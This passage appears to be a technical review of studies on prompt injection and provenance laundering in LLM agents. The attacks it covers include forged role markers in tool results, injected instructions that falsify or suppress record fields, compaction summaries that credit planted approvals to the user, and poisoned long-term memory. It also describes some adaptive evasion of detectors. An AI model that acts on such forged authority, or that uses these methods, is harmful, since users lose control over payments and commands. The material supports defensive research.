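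When the system answered the flagged questions again, laundering fell from 13% to 3% for the explicit instruction and to 7% for the attack without one. The system recovered the correct answer in about 40% of flagged cases. An attacker who adapted to the defence raised nominal laundering from 13% to 21% before correction and from 7% to 12% after correction.

The defence worked less well on models that cite more often. Even without an attack, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini often cited a source other than the most influential one. With a threshold high enough to allow for this, the defence caught no laundering, while with a threshold of zero it wrongly flagged 28% to 45% of answers. It also needs more computation as the number of sources grows, because the model must run once with all the sources and once with each one removed. Three sources require four runs, and twenty would require twenty-one.

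### Asking a model who sent a passage

Asking a model where a passage came from might reveal whether it has mistaken a forged role marker for a real one. If the model attributes a passage inside a tool result to the user, its answer contradicts the platform record, and the software can raise an alarm.

Edelman and colleagues tested Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B in 1,000 conversations per condition. The user quoted part of an earlier message and asked whether they had sent it. Neither model made a mistake in conversations without an attack. When a tool result contained a forged user message, both models misattributed part of that result in all 1,000 conversations. Across the researchers' tests, a model misattributed a passage only if it came from an injection that had fooled the model.

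The model relabels the passage by telling the user that they wrote it, when it came from a tool. This misleads a user who just wants to know the source, but it helps the software by exposing the attack.

The attacker can remove this signal. When the injected text also included an instruction to attribute every message to a tool, Gemma 4 31B exposed none of the 1,000 injections and Qwen3.5-27B exposed 25%. A role probe, which uses the model's activations instead of its answers, still flagged every injection in both models.

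The answer that the attacker requested was correct as a source tag, because the passage had come from a tool. But it was misleading about how the model had treated the passage, because the probe showed that the model still represented part of the tool result as coming from someone else. A correct answer about a passage's origin therefore does not prove that the model acted on that origin, and an auditor who compared the answers with the platform record would have found no discrepancy.

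With this method, the software would also have to ask about each part of every tool result. Edelman and colleagues consider this too much computation for normal use, even if no attacker knows about the check.

### Leaving information out

An attacker who can make the model leave out a true label may not need a false one. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) tested omission in a related setting, where models turn suppliers' and technicians' documents into structured industrial records. The six tasks included summarising chemical hazards, writing maintenance orders, extracting price quotes and preparing quality-control reports.

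Watson and colleagues ran 3,000 trials with injected instructions on five models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Some instructions were to leave out information that belonged in the record (which the researchers call suppression), and others were to replace a true value with a false one (falsification). The other three kinds were meant to override the task, break the required format or leak information.

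Suppression succeeded in 27% of trials on maintenance orders and 78% on quality-control reports, with the other tasks in between. Watson and colleagues suggest that missing information may be more noticeable in some kinds of document than in others. Falsification succeeded in 74% to 97% of trials, depending on the task. Its success rate was close to 100% for most models and reached 100% for GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet was much more resistant, with suppression succeeding in 5% of trials and falsification in 45%. The paper identifies this model as version 4.6 in one place and version 5 in others.

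Falsification may work better because a request to correct a value looks like normal editing. A model that has learned to refuse instructions that openly override its task may still accept a note that a figure is out of date.

The averages combine two routes of attack. In half of the trials, the instruction was inside the source document, where an outside supplier could put it. In the other half, it was at the end of the prompt, which an outsider normally can't edit. Across all five kinds of instruction, 57.0% of attacks succeeded from the document and 73.2% from the prompt. For suppression, the success rate was 22 percentage points higher from the prompt, so the average overstates what a supplier could achieve through a document alone.

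The scoring adds further uncertainty. A program searched each output for signs that the attack had worked. Watson and colleagues did not check whether records written without an attack were correct, so the program may have counted an omission as a successful attack when the model would have left out the detail anyway. It may also have counted some warnings as successes. In one trial, Claude Sonnet reported an attempt to change a price, gave the false price in its warning and used the true price in the record. A search for the false price alone would have counted this output as a successful attack.

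A model that recognises the attack can still do harm by repeating the information. In another trial, Claude Sonnet warned that a document contained a suspicious confidential section, but the warning included the confidential reference number.

A model writes these records, like source tags, from text that an outsider may control, and later readers may rely on them without seeing the original. Omissions are hard to notice in both, because a hazard summary that lacks one hazard can look complete, and a note without a source can look like something the user said. The high falsification rates suggest that any other field a model fills in from untrusted text, including one that names a source, may also be vulnerable.

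But Watson and colleagues didn't test source tags, so the rates they found may not apply to such tags. A supplier is the normal source for its own prices and could put a false price in its document without injecting an instruction. The supplier has no such authority over whether a record names it as the source. The harness also knows which document it passed to the model, so it can restore a missing source name, but it usually has no independent record of a chemical's hazards or a machine's faults.

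Source information can also disappear without an attacker, as Jiao and colleagues found when they split their task into two steps. A model first read the pages and wrote a short briefing about the claim, then answered the question from the briefing alone. In a separate request, the researchers asked the same model to label the type of source behind the claim, and in some runs they attached this label to the briefing. The table gives the results for the 100 claims that depended on one weak source.

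| Model | Weak sources correctly labelled | Called established, briefing only | Called established, briefing and own label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23 | 96 | 73 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55 | 76 | 44 |
| GPT-4o | 97 | 76 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92 | 78 | 8 |

GPT-4o could recognise nearly all the weak sources when asked, but its briefings didn't convey this clearly enough to affect most answers. Attaching its label to the same briefings solved most of the problem. This change helped much less with GPT-4o-mini because most of its labels were wrong.

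The label worked because the answering models followed it, whether or not it was correct. Jiao and colleagues tested this with a deliberately poor labeller, which wrongly labelled 41 of the 100 weak sources as independent evidence. The four answering models called the claim established in 159 of the 164 answers where the label was wrong, and in none of the 236 where it was correct. The labelling errors were accidental, and the researchers did not test whether an attacker could cause them.

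## Forged labels in the summaries agents make of their conversations

A model can read only a limited number of tokens at once. When a long-running agent's conversation nears that limit, the agent writes a summary and the harness replaces most of the conversation with it, a step called compaction. From then on, the agent relies on the summary to know what the user wanted and approved. If the agent attributed a web page's words to the user in the summary, it no longer has the original page to check them against.

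### How compaction works

*Automatic context compaction* (Navid, 2025), a guide for developers who use Anthropic's models, describes how compaction works. The developer's program counts the tokens in the conversation and requests a compaction when the count passes a threshold. A model then summarises the history, and the software replaces the history with the summary. In Navid's example, an agent that handles support tickets replaces 15 messages with one block listing the finished tickets and the next step, which cuts its input from about 5,000 tokens to about 2,000.

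Pi, an open-source coding agent, compacts a conversation by keeping about the last 20,000 tokens word for word and having a model summarise everything older. According to Pi's *Compaction Reference*, this starts by default when fewer than 16,384 tokens of space remain. The summary follows a template with headings such as goal, progress and next steps. The section for constraints and preferences lists requirements the user has mentioned. At the next compaction, the model also receives the previous summary, so it can carry an old mistake forward.

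Before requesting a summary, Pi converts the conversation from a list of messages, each with its own role field, into a single string. In the string, each message starts with a text label that marks it as coming from the user, the assistant or a tool. The stated reason for the conversion is that a model might otherwise treat the messages as a conversation to continue.

### Where the origin is lost

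Dabirsiaghi (2026), of the software-security company Pixee, calls this conversion "flattening" in *Compaction Laundering*. The alternative is role-typed serialisation, in which the harness gives the summariser a list of messages, each with its role in a separate field.

The five flattening harnesses that Dabirsiaghi examined don't escape their own labels when the same characters appear in a tool result. Suppose the club's web page from the earlier example contains a line that starts with the harness's label for the user and then announces the move to Tuesday. This line is part of a tool result in the message list, but in the flattened string it looks like the start of a new message from the user. The harness could have produced the same string if the user had typed the sentence, so even a perfect summariser couldn't tell from the label who wrote it.

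The summariser's task is to record what the user asked for. In the text it receives, the forged statement appears to come from the user, so the summariser copies it accurately without being persuaded of anything. Telling it to ignore commands in the history may not help, because it can record a user's requirement without obeying it. A summariser that is better at preserving requirements should also preserve the forged one more reliably.

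In a role-typed harness, the same line stays inside a message whose role field marks it as tool output. The summariser therefore receives the line's origin along with its text, but this helps only if the summariser uses that information.

### Laundering in nine coding agents

Dabirsiaghi planted a false statement in tool output that the user had already approved a certain command. Dabirsiaghi then ran the compaction prompts of nine coding agents on three models, five times each, formatting the messages as each agent does. Another language model judged whether the summary recorded the approval as the user's own.

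| Harness | Serialisation | Summaries crediting the approval to the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pi | Flattened | 15 of 15 |
| opencode | Flattened | 15 of 15 |
| Aider | Flattened | 15 of 15 |
| OpenHands | Flattened | 14 of 15 |
| Cline | Flattened | 13 of 15 |
| Codex | Role-typed | 0 of 15 |
| Gemini CLI | Role-typed | 0 of 15 |
| Qwen Code | Role-typed | 0 of 15 |
| Continue | Role-typed | 0 of 15 |

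Without the planted statement, no summary from any harness contained a false approval. A single harness with 0 of 15 could still have a true rate of up to about 20%. But the totals, 72 of 75 for the flattening harnesses and 0 of 60 for the role-typed ones, are too far apart to be due to chance.

The harnesses use different compaction prompts, which could account for part of the gap, although Dabirsiaghi describes serialisation as the only variable. A separate test on Pi avoids this problem by keeping the prompt and the planted words the same and removing only the forged label. Laundering fell from 87% to 6%.

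The planted text often survived in role-typed harnesses too. In another check, Codex's summaries kept the approval in all nine runs but attributed it to a document. Dabirsiaghi counts this as survival without laundering, because the true source tag stayed with the text. Searching only for the planted words would not have distinguished these summaries from Pi's.

Making this distinction requires interpreting each summary, so the experiment used a model as the judge. A model from a different family gave the same verdicts on all 18 summaries sampled. Two models can make the same mistakes, and 18 is a small sample, but a few wrong verdicts couldn't explain the gap between the two groups.

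A result of zero is less certain for other kinds of forgery. Dabirsiaghi argues that role-typed harnesses have no in-band marker to forge, but their messages still reach the model as one stream of tokens. Typed-out imitations of chat-template markers fooled models in several of the studies described earlier, and *Compaction Laundering* reports no test of them against role-typed compaction.

### Why Pi has three different rates

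Pi's laundering rate varies across Dabirsiaghi's experiments. It was 100% in the nine-harness comparison and about 68% in a comparison of model families, with 69% for Anthropic, 68% for OpenAI and 67% for Zhipu over 72 runs each. In another experiment it was 87%, counting only planted text with a forged label on the Anthropic and OpenAI models.

These two experiments use the same raw data, so the lower figure probably averages labelled and unlabelled text. About three labelled cases for every unlabelled one would produce that figure. The 100% comes from 15 separate runs with a single planted statement. The three figures are therefore not evidence that Pi became more vulnerable or that the measurements conflict.

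Dabirsiaghi takes the similar rates across three companies' models as evidence that the harness is at fault. This is weaker evidence than the label test, because models from different companies could share a weakness.

### From a false record to an action

In a test of 18 conversations with Pi, 12 summaries credited the planted text to the user after the first compaction. The same 12 conversations still had the error after the fifth compaction, although the model had written a new summary each time. None of Pi's summaries recorded the text's true source, and compaction had discarded the tool result that could have exposed the error.

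Laundering also occurred in all three runs at each of seven conversation lengths, from about 2,800 to 908,000 tokens. But longer conversations made the agent less likely to act on the forged approval. The table shows how often an agent ran the command after reading a summary of a conversation with a forged approval, a real one or none.

| Length of conversation | Forged approval | Real approval | No approval |
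| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 26,000 tokens | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| About 263,000 tokens | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The agent was just as hesitant after a real approval, so there is no sign that it recognised the forgery in longer conversations. With five runs per cell, though, the true rates could differ considerably. Dabirsiaghi suggests that the approval becomes less prominent when the model has to compress more text. The approval's average prominence on a five-point scale fell from 5.0 in the shortest conversations to 3.0 in the longest. The model that scored prominence also wrote the summaries and acted on them in the other tests, so the scores only modestly support this explanation.

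A false restriction can influence an agent as much as a false approval. In another experiment, an agent's next task required it to edit a file in a directory that, according to a summary, the user didn't want it to touch. Of the 48 plans in each group, 92% avoided the file when the restriction came from tool output, 98% when it came from the user and 6% when there was no restriction. Some plans came from flattened versions of Codex and Gemini CLI, which don't flatten conversations in practice, and the agents didn't have to carry out their plans.

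Most of the action tests combined real compaction prompts with artificial conversations and a simple agent that had no approval step or sandbox. One experiment instead ran the actual Pi program with a scripted user. Each of the six poisoned runs was paired with a clean run, in which the web page lacked the forged line. In three poisoned runs, the agent refused the command at first but ran it after compaction. This happened in none of the five usable clean runs. The sixth was unusable because the agent ran the command before compaction.

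These counts are weak evidence by themselves. If the forged line made no difference, all three actions would still fall in the poisoned group about 12% of the time. The summaries add support, although Dabirsiaghi writes in one place that all three credited the approval to the user and in another that one did not. The rate ranged from 0% to 80% depending on what the user typed after compaction, so the figure of about half, which comes from one neutral request to continue, may not apply more widely.

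An agent can also accept the false record and still refuse to act. In one live test, the agent mentioned the earlier approval as fact but declined to run the command. Dabirsiaghi then scripted conversations in which the agent had already inspected the command and written down its objections. The summary still credited the forged approval to the user in 27 of 30 runs, but the recorded objections nearly always stopped the agent, which ran the command in only one run.

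All the tests in which an agent ran commands used OpenAI models. Claude Opus 5 refused to summarise an openly malicious conversation in 10 of 18 runs, which stopped the attack before there was a summary to act on.

### Remedies in the prompt and in the harness

Gemini CLI's compaction prompt includes a rule against following instructions found in the history. Dabirsiaghi tested whether such a rule could protect a flattening harness by applying the prompt to flattened conversations, with and without the rule. The table gives the laundering rates.

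| Model family | Without the rule | With the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 53% | 46% |
| OpenAI | 83% | 62% |
| Zhipu | 86% | 60% |

These averages also include planted text without a forged label. On the Anthropic and OpenAI models, the rule reduced laundering of this unlabelled text from 28% to 3%, but reduced laundering of text with a forged label only from 79% to 69%. This makes sense because a forged label hides the text's source, while unlabelled text still appears under the tool's label in the flattened string, so a careful summariser can identify where it came from.

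Dabirsiaghi also wrote a rule specifically about attributing statements to the right source. It did slightly better than Gemini CLI's rule on the Anthropic model, at 42%, but worse on the other two models.

The harness still has the user's real messages, so it can compare them with every claim that the summary credits to the user, without relying on the summariser's judgement. Exact matching is useless in practice because summaries paraphrase, and it wrongly rejected 72% to 100% of legitimate claims. Dabirsiaghi's version instead tests whether a claim resembles the untrusted text more closely than it resembles anything the user wrote. If so, the harness keeps the claim but relabels it as unattributed.

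At the recommended setting, the check caught 77% of laundering and demoted 2% of legitimate claims. A stricter setting caught 82% and demoted 9%, while the most lenient one caught 56% and demoted almost none. The legitimate claims came from only four conversations, so the error rate could be quite different in other conversations. Dabirsiaghi didn't test attackers who knew about the check, and expects that text imitating the user's wording would probably evade it.

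A simpler remedy is to escape the labels, so that a user label inside a tool result no longer matches a real one. Dabirsiaghi expects this to reduce laundering to the rate for unlabelled text, which was 6% on Pi. But that figure comes from removing the label completely, and the AgentDojo tests with escaped tool output showed that a model can still read an escaped label. The effect of escaping on summarisers therefore needs to be measured separately.

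None of the 60 role-typed runs showed laundering, which directly supports keeping roles typed. Dabirsiaghi reported the missing escaping to the developers of all five flattening harnesses.

### The role of the summary itself

A harness can keep roles separate for the summariser and still assign the finished summary to the wrong role. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex, and the harness inserted the summary as a user message every time. In Codex, a summary that correctly attributes a statement to a document therefore arrives under a user role marker.

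This matters most for software that uses the latest user message to decide what an agent may do. Fei and colleagues tested Progent, a defence that derives a list of permitted actions from the user's request. Progent normally makes this list once per session, but they had it make a new one for each request so that the agent could complete later tasks.

In one test, the user gave the landlord's account number and asked about a notice that contained a different one. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. When Progent worked from the summary, it permitted payment to the account in the notice in 91% of cases with one model writing the permissions, and in 59% with another. It never permitted that payment when it worked from the user's own messages. The notice presented the account number as ordinary data, without a forged user label or instruction.

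OpenAI changed Codex on 15 October 2026 so that the component that reviews an agent's actions treats compaction summaries as the assistant's words. Fei and colleagues rewrote summaries in saved sessions to falsely list a payment as a pending user request. The reviewer approved 5 of 33 such payments before the change and none of 33 after it.

### A fault in the model or in the harness

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) lists "source attribution failure" among the weaknesses of language models, meaning that a model can't reliably tell where each part of its input came from when the input combines text from several sources. Dabirsiaghi instead argues that flattening harnesses remove the information about where text came from before the model sees it.

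Dash and colleagues tested OpenClaw and Hermes, both running the model GPT-OSS-120B. Their compaction attack repeated a malicious message across several inputs so that the summariser would treat it as important. The message reached stored memory in 45% of cases on OpenClaw and 85% on Hermes. Their attacker could not pose as the user, so a forged user label can't explain these results.

But the study counted an attack as successful if the malicious instruction was in memory, regardless of which source the memory credited. In Dabirsiaghi's terms, this is closer to survival than to laundering. The high success rates are therefore consistent with there being no laundering in role-typed harnesses, where planted text could also survive.

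Dash and colleagues attribute the difference between OpenClaw and Hermes to Hermes's more permissive memory policy and lower compaction threshold. The model can't explain it, because both agents used the same one. They also list compaction prompts that don't separate trusted from untrusted sources as a cause, and they recommend that agents track where each memory entry came from. The two papers disagree less than Dabirsiaghi's account of the earlier one suggests.

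Other evidence suggests that the model is the source of the errors. With Gemini CLI's prompt and no protective rule, summarisers credited 28% of unlabelled text to the user, although the tool's label was still in the string. In a related test of long-term memory, *Is it my preference?* (2026) found that three systems told to record a source credited 92% to 100% of entries to their own user. Better models or prompts could reduce such errors.

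They can't reliably fix a forged label in a flattened string, for a reason that a theorem by Fei and colleagues makes precise. Consider any system that decides from text alone whether to permit an action, such as a payment to an account named in a record. Let *p*_L be the probability that it permits the action when a legitimate source wrote the record, and *p*_A the probability when an attacker did. Then:

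*p*_L − *p*_A ≤ TV(*P*_L, *P*_A)

*P*_L and *P*_A are the probability distributions of the whole text in the two cases. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. This distance is zero for a perfect forgery, the case Kawada and Kellis described, and the system must then permit both actions equally often. In practice, the wording or surroundings of a forged line may reveal the forgery, but the attacker chooses the wording.

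Dabirsiaghi's diagnosis is stronger for forged labels in flattened conversations. The label test shows that the forged marker causes most of the laundering, and the harness has the information needed to prevent it. Typed roles can separate the user from a tool, but they can't separate a genuine document from a forged one that arrives through the same tool.

Fei and colleagues found this limit in recent summarisers. When a planted account number came with an instruction, two models marked it as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept it. When it appeared as ordinary data, they mostly kept it without a warning. Documents rarely contain instructions addressed to the model, whereas an account number is normal in a rent notice, so there was little to mark the planted one as suspicious.

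## Origin notes in agent memory: written by the model or recorded by the platform

Long-term memory carries notes from one task to another, sometimes weeks later, so a note about a web page can outlast every other trace of the page. The only remaining sign of the note's origin may then be a label the model wrote into it or a record the platform made.

### From a web page to a later tool call

*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies this process as two tasks. In Task A, an agent reads outside material, such as a web page or an email, and a language model called the memory writer condenses it into notes. In Task B, another request leads the agent to retrieve a note and propose a tool call, such as a payment. The attacker controls only outside material in Task A.

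In one example from Xu and colleagues, a web page mentions a workflow to resume in future tasks, and the writer saves it as the user's own workflow. They call this failure memory provenance laundering. The note no longer contains typical injection wording, so a filter that searched notes for such wording stopped no attacks in most tests. The laundering rate is the share of malicious cases in which the note presents outside content as the user's history, an established workflow or something the user has confirmed. The attack success rate is the share in which the agent then carries out the unauthorised action in Task B.

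The laundering rate and the attack success rate can differ widely. In 96 malicious cases based on AgentDojo, with Qwen2.5-3B as the memory writer, the laundering rate was 99.0% but the attack success rate was only 8.3%. With the larger Qwen2.5-14B, the rates were 100% and 49.0%. A test that only counts harmful actions can therefore miss nearly all the false origin notes in a memory. Conversely, when the agent stored outside text unedited, every attack succeeded although none counted as laundering.

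### Keeping the source in the note's text

An obvious remedy is to tell the memory writer to record where its information came from. Xu and colleagues tried this without software to enforce the result. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Cases and memory writer | Ordinary notes | Notes with origin cues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic, Qwen2.5-3B | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| Synthetic, Llama3-8B | 100% | 100% |
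| AgentDojo, Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 21.9% |

The cues didn't help in any of these settings. The first increase is only three more successful attacks in 30 cases and could be chance, but the last, from 8 to 21 in 96 cases, is harder to dismiss. A writer that tries to record more may also preserve more of the details an attack needs, though Xu and colleagues didn't test this explanation. In a fourth setting, attacks fell from 100% to 0% with the cues, which they attribute to how they converted the data.

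Both writers in the table are small models from 2024. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each with seven sets of instructions for writing memories. The tests used pairs of conversations containing the same claim, which came from the user in one conversation and from a source that couldn't speak for the user, such as a tool or the assistant, in the other.

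In 48 of the 49 combinations, some notes gave the second kind of claim more authority than its source allowed. This happened to 17.8% of such claims on average. The writers left out another 74.0% and kept only 8.2% with the source's limits intact, which means much of the apparent safety came from omitting claims. When the researchers required the writers to keep the claim, 55.8% gained authority. Adding an instruction to preserve the speaker, any uncertainty and any endorsement by the user reduced this to 9.9%. Newer models can therefore keep most origins in the text when told to.

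The model that later reads a note may still disregard its source. Zhan, Guo and colleagues gave seven models prepared notes and a task that depended on them. The models took the prohibited action in 50.3% of cases when the note gave no source, and naming the source in the text reduced this only to 40.5%. A separate label stating what the note could authorise reduced it to 5.8%, or 2.7% when the text also named the source. These labels were always correct, but the models could ignore them.

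*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) suggests that agents respond more to how confidently a note is worded than to its source. Five models controlled access to a system using a false note that Alice was an administrator. When the note stated this flatly, each model wrongly granted 81% of requests. The rate was the same when the note falsely cited a "system of record". Attributing the claim to a user clearly reduced the rate for only one model, to 47%. Saying that Alice was "probably" an administrator reduced the rate to between 0% and 40%. The scenarios were small and artificial, but they show that naming a source in a note can make little difference.

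Naming the correct source mattered much more in *Is it my preference?*, where an outsider's preference for a certain tool entered an agent's memory. With the memory system A-MEM, agents chose the attacker's tool about 96% of the time when the note attributed the preference to their own user, and 9% of the time when it attributed it to the outsider. If the note mentioned the outsider but still treated the preference as the user's, the rate was 90%. Attribution may have helped here and not in Kwon's tests because a stranger's statement about Alice's access rights may still be evidence, whereas a stranger's taste in tools gives an agent no reason to share it.

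### Inferring the origin from the wording

Xu and colleagues also tested a self-questioning defence, which infers a note's origin from its text before allowing an action, on 726 recorded agent runs. Of these, 97 contained legitimate, user-confirmed actions. A strict version, which required apparent confirmation, blocked every attack but also every legitimate action. A permissive version, which also accepted apparent user history, allowed 97.9% of the legitimate actions and 98.4% of the attacks. Once a writer has presented outside content as user history, the note's wording may contain nothing that distinguishes it from real user history.

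Kwon found a similar trade-off. Telling agents not to trust a note prevented wrong decisions in nearly every test, but in the access-control test the agents also referred every request to a person when the note was correct.

Strict self-questioning worked in a small browser test with 11 attacks and 5 legitimate actions, because the legitimate notes contained an explicit marker of confirmation. But an outsider can type the same marker. In 42 more cases, Xu and colleagues put false claims of user confirmation into outside text. Defences that accepted confirmation from the text remained unsafe, while those that blocked anything resembling an action also blocked legitimate requests. A system that checked the platform's own record of confirmations rejected the forged confirmations and accepted the real ones.

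### The platform record and the lowest-authority rule

That system is the researchers' proposed defence, the Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall. It stores each memory as a record with six fields:

*m* = (*c*, *s*, *τ*, *h*, *r*, *e*)

Here *c* is the note's text, *s* its source, *τ* its trust level, *h* the history of how software or a model transformed it, *r* its risk labels, and *e* a flag for content that came from outside. The model writes only *c*. The platform sets the source from the channel the material arrived through and takes confirmations from its log of the user's actions in the interface. A claim in the text that the user confirmed something does not change *τ*.

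*From Agent Traces to Trust (2026)*, a survey of how agents can record evidence, recommends similar fields, plus fields for which agent wrote the entry and the evidence behind it. Without these fields, a later check can examine only the note's content.

The trust levels, from lowest to highest, are unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. A memory can combine several sources, so Xu and colleagues limit the authority of each claim in it separately:

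authority(*q*) ≤ min { authority(*oᵢ*) : *oᵢ* supports *q* }

The claim *q* is something an action depends on, such as an account number, and the *oᵢ* are the sources that support it. The claim can have no more authority than its least trusted source, unless the platform has logged a confirmation for the same user, target, type of action and scope.

Before a tool call, a gate compares this authority with the level the action requires. The gate is ordinary software and doesn't use a model to judge the text.

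| Type of action | Lowest trust level allowed | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading | External | Searching, inspecting a page |
| Navigation | User history | Opening a saved workflow |
| Outside effects | User-confirmed | Sending an email, deleting a file |
| Purchases | User-confirmed | Paying, booking |
| Credentials | User-confirmed | Changing a password |

Suppose a user tells an agent to pay a club's fee every January, and the agent finds the club's account number on a web page. The memory writer combines the two in one note: "The user pays the club fee every January to account 4471." The timing came from the user, so it has the authority of user history. The account number came from the web page, but the note makes it sound like part of the user's habit.

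The next January, the agent retrieves the note and proposes a payment to account 4471. The gate matches the account number in the tool call to the one in the memory record and finds that the record's authority is external. A payment requires user confirmation, so the gate refuses the call and the software asks the user to confirm the account. If the user does, the platform logs a confirmation for that account and the payment can go ahead. The agent could have used the note to look up the club's page without asking the user, because reading requires only external authority.

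The rule would be much more disruptive if it applied to the whole note, because the user's instruction about January would also count as external. Zhan, Guo and colleagues tested an even broader version, which gave every note the lowest authority of any source in the conversation. Models completed 5.1% of authorised tasks, compared with 53.9% when each note had its correct label.

### Whether the premises hold

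The argument for platform records assumes that outsiders can't write the origin field, that the platform fills it in correctly, and that the gate matches each action to the right memory. If all three assumptions hold, outside text can't authorise a high-risk action by itself, however persuasive it is.

Xu and colleagues deliberately corrupted records to test what happens when the first premise fails. When they forged confirmations in 10% of cases, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. When they mislabelled 10% of high-risk actions as reading, 11.2% succeeded. When they changed the source of 10% of records from external to user history, no attacks succeeded, because high-risk actions require confirmation and user history isn't enough.

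The success rates are close to the share of records that the researchers corrupted. The rates show that a forged confirmation defeats the gate, but they don't measure how difficult it would be to forge one. An attacker might also persuade the user to give a real confirmation, a case that Xu and colleagues exclude from their guarantee.

The second premise depends on what the field is meant to record. In *Is it my preference?*, memory systems misattributed the outsider's preference even though the platform had correctly recorded which agent published the post. The post quoted a conversation with someone described only as the user, so knowing the channel wasn't enough to tell whose preference it was. A gate could still treat the post as external and refuse a purchase based on it, but it might not stop the mistaken preference from influencing a harmless search.

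A platform must also identify each note's source. Zhan, Guo and colleagues used a model to choose the message that best supported each note, then a fixed rule to turn that message's role into a label. The labels matched the reference labels for 98.7% of 4,453 notes and gave too much authority to 0.6%. With these labels, unauthorised actions fell from 59 in 350 cases to none, while the success rate for authorised tasks stayed at about 40%. The test didn't include attempts to mislead the model that chose the messages, so the error rate could be higher under attack.

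If a field is missing, the firewall treats it as unknown and refuses high-risk actions. Removing the source from 20% of records let no attacks through but reduced the success rate of legitimate actions to 81.4%.

For the third premise, the firewall looks for a memory identifier in the proposed tool call. If it finds none, it compares the call's targets, such as accounts and web addresses, with those in the records. When several memories match, it uses the lowest authority among them. When the match is unclear, it considers every memory the agent retrieved. This rule blocked all 50 attacks and allowed all 50 legitimate actions in a test designed to confuse it with shared targets, aliases and partial matches.

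The agent also has to retrieve the right memory. When Xu and colleagues added 20 distracting notes per task and the agent retrieved ten, 20.6% of legitimate actions failed because the confirmed note was missing. When it retrieved 20, 1.0% failed.

The firewall's 0% attack success rate in the main tests follows from its design. Every attack required an action that needed confirmation, and no record contained a confirmation, so the gate had to refuse the action regardless of the note's content. Xu and colleagues calculate from 629 blocked attacks that the true success rate is probably below 0.5%. Their calculation accounts for sampling error, but not for errors in records they assumed were correct.

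The 100% success rate for legitimate actions also needs careful interpretation, because those cases came with recorded confirmations. On AgentDojo with notes from Qwen2.5-14B, only 4.2% of confirmed actions succeeded with no defence, compared with 100% with the firewall. A gate can only stop actions, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. Something else must explain the increase, perhaps the additional information in the firewall's records.

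### Showing a label and enforcing it

A correct platform record can still fail if software only shows it to the model. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) compared shown and enforced labels on six recent models in the same simulated office job. Over 60 sessions, an assistant read documents, saved notes and handled requests that included payments. Some documents contained planted false details or standing instructions, 150 per model, and a later request depended on each one.

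In one condition, the platform labelled every note as trusted or untrusted and showed the label to the model. In another, it also stopped untrusted notes from causing consequential actions unless a simulated user approved them. The table gives the share of planted items that caused a wrong action.

| Model | No defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
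| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Showing the label was almost enough for four models. When a trusted note conflicted with an untrusted one and a model used one of them, it chose the trusted note in all 990 cases. When the models had only untrusted notes, Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku never used one for a consequential action, but Terra did in 145 of 214 cases and Llama in 347 of 349.

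These results suggest that the findings from small models may not apply to all models, but a developer can't assume that the next version of a model will respect labels as well as the last. Enforcement removes this dependence on the model but adds some dependence on the user. The simulated user wrongly approved one in ten bad requests, and these approvals caused all of Llama's remaining failures. When the user approved half of the bad requests, Llama's attack success rate rose to 15.3%.

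Enforcement also lowered the share of requests completed correctly without involving the user when no attacker was present. The share was 86% for every model, compared with 89% to 100% without the defence. The remaining 14% came from 15 legitimate outside facts in the 105 requests, because the assistant had to check each one with the user once. The platform then stored the fact as the user's own statement.

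When the platform showed labels without enforcing them, the careful models completed fewer requests without asking the user. Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku completed only 70% to 75% this way. In this condition, the platform could merge a user's answer with an untrusted note on the same topic and give the merged note the lower trust level, so the model asked again. Of Sonnet's 130 exchanges with the user, 55 were about something the user had already answered. The enforced version never merged trusted and untrusted notes.

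Source records also helped with cleanup. When Motwani withdrew the documents containing planted items, 67% to 93% of the planted items that undefended agents had saved stayed in memory because the notes didn't identify their sources, while none stayed when the notes had labels. The study didn't check how many legitimate notes were also lost. Its attacks were simple and didn't adapt to the defence, so a determined attacker might do better against the models that only saw labels.

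### Origin-bound authority and its proof

In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Louck (2026) proposes a similar defence based on "non-malleable, origin-bound authority". The platform assigns authority when it stores a memory, and rewriting the memory can't raise that authority. Anything derived from an untrusted source stays untrusted, including a summary by the agent or the output of a trusted tool that received untrusted input.

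Such a memory can support a consequential action only if the user approves that specific action or at least two independent trusted sources confirm the value the action uses. In the club example, the agent could use the account number without asking the user if the company's payment register and the bank both confirmed it. Ten web pages repeating the number would not count as confirmation, and neither would a line on one of them saying that the bank had verified it.

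Louck specified these rules in TLA+, a formal language for describing systems, and had a program check every reachable state of a small model. The model has three memory slots, at most two sessions and a requirement for two trusted sources. The checker found no unauthorised action caused by an untrusted memory in any of the 3,270 states. When the gate relied on a memory's content, or on a derivation record that rewriting could break, the checker found a way past it in which the agent stored outside text, paraphrased it and then acted on it.

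One such sequence proves that a defence can fail but does not show how often it will. For larger systems, Louck's program checked that every permitted step preserves the security condition. The argument that this holds for any number of memories and sessions was made partly by hand.

The proof assumes that the platform labels every origin correctly and that the trusted sources are independent. In a test with two compromised sources, attacks succeeded 67% of the time when the sources were independent. When both belonged to the same organisation, the platform counted them as one source and blocked every attack.

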